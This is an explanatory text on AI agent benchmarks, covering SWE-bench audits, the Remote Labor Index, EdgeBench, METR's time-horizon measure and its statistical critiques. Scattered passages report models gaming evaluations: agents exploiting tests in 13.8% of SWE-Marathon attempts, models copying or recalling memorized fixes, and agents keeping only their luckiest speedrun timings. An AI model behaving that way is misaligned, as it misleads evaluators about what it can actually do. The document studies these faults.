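In an agent benchmark, testers give a model a job, some tools and a working environment, such as a computer with a software project on it. They let it take a limited number of steps, then check the result. The score is usually the share of jobs completed. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the best-known example, *SWE-bench*, from problems that users had reported to open-source Python projects.

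### From a bug report to hidden tests

One SWE-bench task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function kernS crashed when given the text "(2*x)/(x-1)", because it used a variable before giving it a value. The agent receives this report and a copy of the whole project as it stood before the fix. It might search the code for the function, reproduce the crash, edit a file, run the code again and submit its changes.

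The testers then run tests the agent has never seen. One calls kernS with the same text and checks that the result equals 2x/(x − 1). This test fails on the old code and must pass on the new code. Other tests passed before the change and must still pass, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. If any of these tests fails, the agent gets no credit.

Jimenez and colleagues collected tasks like this automatically. They started with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 projects and kept those that developers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix, which left 2,294 usable tasks. The average project had 438,000 lines of code, and the average fix changed 33 of them. Much of the work is therefore finding where to make the change, whereas a HumanEval problem names the function to write.

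The first models tested were not yet agents. They wrote their changes in a single answer, using files selected by a keyword search. The best of them, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. It resolved 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that the real fix had changed, and only 5.9% when they cut those files down to the passages around the change, so finding the right place to edit was not its only difficulty.

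### Unfair tasks and remembered answers

Some SWE-bench tasks were nearly impossible for reasons unrelated to skill. In one, a user reported that a function in the library scikit-learn ignored a setting called "copy". The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording the developers had chosen in a discussion the agent couldn't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, three to a task. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions.

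OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the SWE-bench tasks reviewed and built SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the rest. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on Verified, compared with 16% on the full benchmark. Some of the gain came from removing unfair tasks rather than from Verified's larger share of quick fixes, because scores also rose within each level of difficulty.

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%), which make up 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score was about 84%, and the best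 models had almost reached it.

Models also passed tasks they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. Each reproduced some of the fixes or descriptions in detail, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID. OpenAI did not estimate how much memorization had raised the scores, but it stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

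### A harder successor with similar faults

Researchers had already extended SWE-bench. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) has 1,632 tasks in seven programming languages. *SWE-Bench Pro* focuses on larger changes, which average 107 lines across four files. To reduce leakage into training data, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) chose projects for *SWE-Bench Pro* whose licences discourage commercial reuse and bought private code from start-ups. They also added written requirements to each task so that the hidden tests would be fair.

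OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure makes this rise look faster than it was. It matches the score Deng and colleagues report for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort with a limit of $2 per task. In their main results, which had no such limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43.6%. The gain from that score is 37 points instead of 57.

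The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an independent audit of 100 of its tasks. The audit found that many tests barely checked the required change. One task required letting people register without an email address, but its tests always supplied one. Another task had a test that only incorrect code could pass. OpenAI's audit later found 200 broken tasks when AI agents did most of the reviewing and 249 when engineers did. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported.

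The best model's score of 80.3% corresponds to 587 tasks, but even the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. The same review found weak tests to be the main fault in only about 30 tasks. On the other broken tasks it passed, the model must have guessed what the tests required or known something about the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

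### One model, several scores

A graph connecting Claude 2's 1.96% to the 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro would combine results from different tasks and different scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions). The table shows how much one model's score can change with the test conditions.

| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | SWE-bench Lite (300 easier tasks) | 2.7% | 28.3% | Scaffold |
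| GPT-4o | SWE-bench | 16% | 33.2% | Full set, then Verified |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 33% | 62.2% | Scaffold |
| GPT-5, high effort | SWE-Bench Pro, $2 limit | 8.4% | 25.9% | Written requirements added |
| GPT-5, high effort | SWE-Bench Pro | 25.9% | 41.8% | $2 limit removed |

OpenAI published the first two pairs of scores, and Deng and colleagues published the two for GPT-5. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) reported the Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, where they compared their own simple scaffold with the best public one.

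Comparisons between models also depend on these conditions. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on Verified with the best of several open-source scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same with a simple scaffold and nearly twice as high with the best public one.

Testers can keep a series consistent by running every model themselves, but improving their scaffold then breaks the series. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and token limits in February 2026, and scores rose significantly, so its *SWE-bench Verified* shows only the newer runs by default. It also notes that developers left out different tasks that wouldn't run on their systems, so OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. These omissions matter much less than a scaffold change. Epoch AI itself leaves out 16 tasks, which could change a score by at most 3.2 points.

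### Work that clients paid for

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to paid work than any of these coding tests. The researchers bought most of its 240 projects from freelancers who had already completed them. Each project includes the original brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The projects range from architecture and product design to video games and data analysis. They took a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, though some took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

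An agent receives the brief and files. Trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. The main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

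In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six of the 230 projects that Mazeika and colleagues keep private for testing. With that many projects, a score of 2.5% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the automation rate could barely separate the agents they tested. Evaluators therefore also compared the work of two agents at a time, and the researchers turned these verdicts into Elo ratings. The freelancers' work scores 1,000, and a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison. All the agents scored well below 1,000, but Mazeika and colleagues found that models were steadily improving.

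Evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but that is weak evidence of careful judgement when almost all the work is unacceptable. Two evaluators who each approved 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement on borderline work matters more when agents complete a larger share of the projects.

The automation rate also differs from the share of the money an agent could earn. An agent that completed only the cheaper half of the projects would score 50% but earn at most about a sixth of the total value of all the projects, since none of those it completed cost more than $200. Mazeika and colleagues therefore report dollars earned separately. They also left out work that requires talking to the client, which is a large part of many freelance jobs.

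GDPval, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2025, also relies on experts to judge finished work. Professionals write the tasks privately, and trained reviewers judge each result as a whole. Its gold subset has 220 tasks. According to Mazeika and colleagues, models were already near human parity on GDPval when the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The two results are compatible because GDPval covers work common to many professions, such as writing, web research and administration, while the Remote Labor Index consists of entire projects, many of them visual. A model could do most steps of a project well and still deliver something no client would accept.

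### A forecast for January 2026

Forecasters of agent scores could no longer start from training compute, because most leading developers had stopped publishing it. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used release date instead, in two steps:

Elo = a × date + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c × Elo + d)))

Elo here is a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The two-step method first fits a straight line to the leading models' Elo ratings over time, then converts Elo into a benchmark score using an S-curve like those used to convert loss into accuracy. In tests on older data from 38 models and six ordinary benchmarks, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from date and 19.7 for the two-step method with compute in place of date.

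For January 2026, the forecast score on SWE-bench Verified was 54% for agents with a simple scaffold and 87% for the best public systems. The best reported score the following month was 80.9%, so the second forecast was about six points too high, which is a good result for a forecast made almost a year ahead. However, the forecasts used an S-curve with a maximum of 100%, while OpenAI's audit found that the highest score a model could fairly achieve was near 84%. Memorized answers may also have raised the actual score, so the close match is not strong evidence that the method predicts coding ability.

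The forecast for simple scaffolds was too low. GPT-5 Mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, scored 59.9% on a leaderboard where every model has only a command line. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low because their method did not account for the growing use of test-time compute.

They were much less certain about RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from the evaluation group METR, for which they had scores from only eight models. Their best guess was that agents would match the expert baseline around December 2026, but the 95% range ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

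### Twelve hours on one task

ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures how an agent's score rises during a long run. It has 134 tasks in science, software, optimization, office work, formal mathematics and games, which took human experts an average of 57 hours each. Agents work for at least 12 hours, test their own work as they go, and submit versions to a separate system that scores them by hidden criteria and returns feedback.

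Zhu and colleagues ran five models three times on each task and averaged the best score reached by each point in time. The averages followed the S-curve that Khatri and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning, with hours in place of training compute and a starting score of zero:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid the time needed to reach half of it, and β the steepness. Zhu and colleagues call this a log-sigmoid because it is an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of time. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve.

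The explanation Zhu and colleagues offer is that an agent's early successes help it to find later ones. If x is the share of the attainable score already gained, then

dx / d(ln t) = β × x × (1 − x).

Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and again at the end because little remains to be gained. Solving this equation gives the curve above. Using log time also assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies how much an agent must search.

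The formula fits every model closely, with an R² of at least 0.997, partly because a best-so-far score can never fall and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the sudden jumps and long plateaus in individual runs. Three other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39, so the data support an S-shape but barely favor this formula or the theory behind it. In a better test, the formula was fitted to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest of the 12-hour run with a typical error below one point. Zhu and colleagues say the formula can fail when tasks have severe bottlenecks or when agents reach the halfway point at very different times on different tasks.

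On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points in one continuous 12-hour run, compared with 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour runs, which suggests that its gains from extra time did not come only from having more chances to get lucky. Increasing its context window from 200,000 tokens to a million added 4.4 points at 12 hours on a set of 42 tasks. In the main comparison, Opus had the million-token window and GPT-5.5 had one of 256,000 tokens, so Opus's lead of 2.9 points may come partly from this difference.

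Zhu and colleagues also report that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. They measured it as the points gained in two hours on 18 tasks, chosen because all the models did similarly badly on their first attempt, averaging about 7 points. Using such tasks helps separate learning from prior knowledge. The trend can't last, though, because a model that gained 20 points could double that gain only twice on a 100-point scale.

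### Fewer results for more computation

*SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 long software tasks, and agents use an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt. One attempt at every task therefore takes about 544 million tokens, not far below the 660 million over which Kaplan and colleagues averaged their loss, but it produces only 20 passes or failures. At a score of 30%, the standard error is about ten points, so a single run can distinguish two models only if their scores are far apart. In 13.8% of attempts, agents tried to exploit the tests or the environment instead of doing the work, so testers have to inspect the runs as well as count the passes.

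Human grading removes some of the faults of automatic tests, but it is slow and expensive, which makes frequent retesting harder. The extra expense is easiest to justify when someone needs to know whether agents can do a particular kind of work. A client who knows nothing about language models can understand an automation rate, but not a loss in nats.

These scores are much less useful to a developer planning a training run. Pimpale and colleagues' method predicts roughly when the best available agent will reach a score, and the EdgeBench curve predicts how much further an existing agent will get if it keeps working. Neither predicts how much better an agent would be if its developer used ten times as much compute to train the model.

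## Task length in human working time, 2025 to 2026

Scores of 80% on SWE-Bench Pro and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index have no common unit, and neither test can be used to compare a model from 2026 with one from 2019. METR, the evaluation group behind RE-Bench, proposed rating every task by the time a skilled person needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes.

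The 50-minute figure measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### Timing people, then testing models

Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks from three suites.

| Suite | Tasks | Time for a skilled person | Example |
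|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (software atomic actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST (software, machine learning, cybersecurity, reasoning) | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Write a script that converts data to another format, given examples (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 7 | 8 hours | Open-ended research engineering |

The SWAA tasks were written to measure models from before 2023, so the early part of the trend depends on questions that take a person a few seconds.

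METR then paid people to do the tasks and timed them, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the agents. They had about five years of relevant experience on average. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. On the longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes of 30 and 120 minutes give a length of 60 minutes.

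Next, METR runs each model on the tasks, currently six times on each, and looks for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring. It fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t).

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time t doubles. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is 50%.

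If a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.7, a 240-minute task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are −1.4 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^1.4), or about 20%. An 80% chance of success requires log-odds of ln 4, or 1.39, which the model reaches on tasks about two doublings shorter than the horizon, or about 15 minutes long. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

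The two figures are not independent, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) warns that getting better at very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. The extra successes flatten the whole curve, including the part that describes short tasks.

The last step is to plot the horizons on a logarithmic scale against release date and fit a straight line. For 13 leading models released from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Continuing the line gives a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the forecast date would be only 3.3 doublings later, or just under two years.

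### Whose hour it is

Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to make a few repairs to METR's own code. METR bases its task lengths on how long newcomers take, so a one-hour horizon corresponds to what a new hire or freelancer could do in an hour. The horizon on those repairs would have been a few minutes if measured against the maintainers.

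The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but their scores rose at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) names the narrow range of tasks as an important limitation of the original study. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons themselves differed widely in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a reported horizon is incomplete without its field.

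### Why horizons can grow exponentially

Steady gains in reliability could produce this trend. As with an answer that counts only if every token is right, a model with the same small, independent chance ε of a fatal error at each of n steps finishes with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, or about exp(−εn). Setting this equal to a success rate q gives the number of steps that the model completes at that rate:

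n ≈ −ln(q) / ε.

The model has about an even chance of finishing 69 steps if its error rate is 1% per step, and 139 steps if it is 0.5%. If developers cut the error rate by a constant proportion each year, the horizon grows exponentially, even though accuracy on a single step barely changes. For the horizon to double every seven months, the error rate must fall by about 70% a year.

METR's results don't fit the assumption of independent errors very well. If errors were independent, the 80% horizon would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third, of the 50% horizon, but the measured ratio is about a fifth. Success at four times the 50% horizon would be 0.5⁴, or 6%, compared with 20% in the logistic example. Success falls more slowly with length than it would with independent errors, partly because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours,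 GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, six attempts at a task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time.

The formula also assumes that every error is fatal, but agents can notice and fix their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues think the horizon grew mainly because models became more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. Raising the share of errors a model corrects from 90% to 95% halves the errors that remain, which doubles the horizon even if the model makes as many mistakes as before. If models learned to correct nearly all their errors, the horizon could grow faster than exponentially, so the calculation gives no reason to expect a constant doubling time.

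Whitfill and colleagues (2025) compared time horizons with training compute and found that both had grown by a factor of three to four a year. A tenfold increase in compute therefore accompanied a roughly tenfold increase in the horizon. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the same increase in compute lowers loss by only about 11%. But developers were also improving their algorithms, data and post-training over those years, so the comparison can't show how much the horizon would grow if they increased only compute. A forecaster who assumes that the horizon will keep growing in proportion to compute is also assuming that those other improvements will continue.

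### Running out of long tasks

*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours, the range that contained the time horizons of the best 2025 models. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could, perhaps unintentionally, raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73, dropped 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring was faulty, or a model could cheat. The table shows how these changes affected the estimates, in minutes.

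| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

The estimates fell for the oldest of these models and rose for the newer ones, which makes the trend line steeper. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. METR attributes most of the revision to chance and to the new tasks, which it says probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It had also moved its tests to different software, which changed some estimates noticeably. On the original tasks, for example, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164.

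The new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Timing people on such tasks is expensive. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has used for skilled machine-learning work, four attempts at an eight-hour task cost $4,800, and four attempts at a 100-hour task cost $60,000. If half the attempts fail, as on the longer tasks in the original suite, only two of the four give usable times.

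By February 2026 the suite was too easy again. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is more than 12 times the lower one, a gap equal to about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

The interval is so wide because the suite has few tasks near the 50% point, and Opus 4.6 produced even fewer failures there. The suite had 19 software tasks with an estimated length of over eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. Estimating where the curve crosses 50% requires failures as well as successes, so a few lucky runs or one badly estimated task length could move the result by many hours.

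The fitting program contained an error until March 3, 2026. It applied an extra penalty that kept it from finding the best-fitting curve, as METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter called version 1.1 "nearly saturated". In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Harder tasks and open-ended ones

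METR published results from a new task suite in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold rise each year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested.

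The 27-hour figure and the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 come from different tasks, so comparing them doesn't give a reliable growth rate. The increase from 12 to 27 hours is a little over one doubling between February and November, whereas a doubling every 3.6 months would give two and a half. The range for Opus 4.6 was also wide enough to fit either rate.

The new suite also includes work that a program can't mark. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, gives the results of two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks. Reinforcement learning is a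 plausible reason that models do better on tasks where a program can check the answer, since it works best on them. Those tasks are also the easiest to turn into a time horizon.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a larger gap, using data from OpenAI and Google on AI use inside those companies. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolated ones.

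The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain because Naam did not have METR scores for all these models and estimated their horizons from an index that combines many benchmarks. Naam also discusses the possibility that real work includes requests nobody could fulfil. If 15% of requests were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain by conversion errors alone, and it is consistent with the earlier results on messy tasks and on maintainers' speed. For decisions about staffing a research team, the companies' internal figures deserve more weight than METR's.

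### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a forecast comparing AI training with brains and evolution, predicted the longest 50% horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. At the time, the best model had a horizon of about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra's median was 24 hours because progress might have sped up. The 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours.

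Two weeks later, version 1.1 gave the doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. At that rate, five hours would grow to a little over 40 by the end of December, at the top of Cotra's range. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 followed. By March 5, Cotra, then working at METR, considered the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

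The 27 hours METR reported in November is close to the January median and far below the March revision. But Cotra's forecasts were for tasks like those in the old suite, and METR measured the 27 hours on harder ones. A model could have a horizon of 27 hours on the new tasks and a much longer one on the old, so the result doesn't show which forecast was better. Cotra had warned that METR might struggle to create new tasks similar enough to the old ones to measure such long horizons.

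Cotra also questioned whether the measure makes sense for very long tasks. Several people can't usefully share the work of finding one bug, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A month's work on an online shop is easier to divide, because one person can build the checkout while another builds the inventory page. If every long project were a collection of shorter ones, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, and its horizon would have no upper limit.

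Under METR's definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than one long task. Software projects are harder to classify because their pieces have to fit together. Cotra doubts that they divide cleanly and guesses that splitting up a six-month project well enough for workers who never see the whole might itself be a two-month task. One of Cotra's colleagues suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would give a lower rating to projects that are long only because there is a lot to do.

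### Is each doubling equally hard?

METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling in task length lowers a model's log-odds of success by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f, a spline, which can only rise or stay level:

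ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t).

Each model has its own ability α, but all models share β and f. The curve f therefore shows how a task's difficulty for AI systems changes with the time it takes humans.

The spline relating difficulty to task length was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 30-minute task is not much harder for these models than a 3-minute one, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes a smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. Models passing through the flat stretch would appear to improve very fast on METR's chart. The spline predicted success better than the straight line on results held back from the fit.

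This is the problem of equal intervals again. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result affects how to interpret that growth, especially any claim that progress sped up or slowed down while the best models were in the flat region.

*BRIDGE* (2026) had found a strong linear relationship between task difficulty and the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks (R² of 0.81). The two results are compatible because the tasks range from seconds to many hours, and a line can fit such a wide range well overall while missing a flat stretch in the middle. BRIDGE used its line to estimate how long people would need for tasks from how models did on them. That could save much of the cost of timing people, but any bend in the true relationship would cause errors in the estimated times.

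The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human timing and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in task times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

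If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles. On a logarithmic scale, this moves the whole line up without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. The slope can change only if the percentage error varies with task length. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which the public data can't rule out. The measured times for hard tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the reported growth would be too slow.

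*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable statistical models to the version 1.1 results. The models matched the data about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

Changing the definition of success has an even larger effect than changing the statistics. People fail at long tasks too, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the task length at which a model stops being more reliable than people, instead of the length at which its success rate falls to 50%. By that measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months by METR's measure over the same period.

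Part of the difference comes from the slopes of the success curves. Suppose the log-odds of success fall by 0.7 with each doubling in task length for a model and by 0.3 for people. An improvement that doubles the model's 50% horizon raises its log-odds by 0.7 at every length. The point where the model's curve crosses the human curve then moves by 0.7/(0.7 − 0.3), or 1.75 doublings. As the slopes become more alike, the same improvement moves the crossing point further, and small errors affect it much more. The faster trend is useful for estimating when models will be as reliable as people, but it isn't evidence that models' ability is growing three times as fast as METR thought.

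### When the budget matters

Time horizons also don't measure cost or partial progress. A model that completes an eight-hour task gets the same credit whether it spent $5 or $5,000, and one that narrowly misses the passing score gets the same credit as one that achieved nothing. These omissions become serious when agents keep improving at budgets comparable to a person's pay, as they did in the studies of test-time compute.

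In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon for tasks with a continuous score, such as making a program run faster. It plots the score an agent reaches against the money spent, including the cost of experiments, and does the same for people. If s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the agent's and the person's scores after spending x dollars, the expenditure horizon is the largest x for which

s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x).

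The agent is a better buy than a person only below that budget. The measure assumes that agents make quick gains and then level off while people keep improving, which METR considers a good description of agents so far.

METR tried the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two frequent contributors suggested that each further 1% cut in training time took about 16 hours of work, so METR put the human cost at very roughly $2,500 per 1%. If an agent's progress levels off after a 1.2% gain, its expenditure horizon is about $3,000, the cost of achieving the same gain with human labor.

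The agents started from a record of 85.56 seconds and spent over $10,000. Their expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed their final programs again, because they had only kept the luckiest runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though The Decoder reports that these were small compared with the estimated $250,000 of human effort that had gone into the contest. It also notes that METR had not tested the newest models.

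A developer can use this measure, unlike a time horizon, to decide how much of a research budget to spend on agents. But it requires a task where progress is fairly smooth and easy to check, and where the cost of human progress is known. It also doesn't account for people and agents working together, who may achieve more than either would alone.

Like the time horizon, this measure stops working once agents are good enough. If an agent beats people at every budget, the two curves never cross. In that case, METR suggests comparing how much people and agents each spend to reach a fixed score. If a person needs $2,500 for a 1% gain and an agent needs $250, the human cost is ten times the agent's, and that ratio can keep rising long after agents have overtaken people.

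## What happens to a trend when its measure changes

Most measures of AI performance have stopped distinguishing between the best models within a few years. A trend over a longer period therefore has to combine several measures, and the change from one to the next can alter the trend's slope even if the models improved at a constant rate. Changing the measure can also reverse a conclusion about whether the gap between two groups of models is narrowing.

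### Putting many tests on one scale

Item response theory starts from a table of who answered which questions correctly, and uses it to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Because both are on one scale, it can compare people who sat different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to AI models. It combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model, according to Epoch AI, which publishes it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the equation for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

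score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b))).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, or discrimination. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% if the slope is 1 and 95% if the slope is 3. Epoch AI points out that a steep benchmark is likely to saturate quickly, while a shallow one can separate models over a wider range of ability.

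Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on a single scale. Suppose a model scores 80% on an old test and 20% on a new one, and both tests have a slope of 1. Its log-odds of success are 1.39 on the old test and −1.39 on the new one, so the new test is 2.8 units harder. A later model that scores 50% on the new test must then be 1.4 units more capable than the first, even if it was never tested on the old one.

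One shared model is enough here only because the slopes are known. To compare two unknown slopes, researchers need at least two models of different ability, each scored on both tests. If the better model's log-odds are higher by 0.5 on the old test and by 1.5 on the new one, the new test is three times as steep.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models do little to connect the benchmarks. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks was the hardest to estimate, because few models did well on them and so most scores were on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks.

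The equation leaves the unit and zero point of the capability scale arbitrary. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, as does adding 10 to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving Winogrande, the pronoun test, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. A one-unit gain in capability therefore raises a model's predicted log-odds on Winogrande by 1. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 corresponds to a predicted Winogrande score of 83%, and GPT-5's capability of 2.65 corresponds to 93%.

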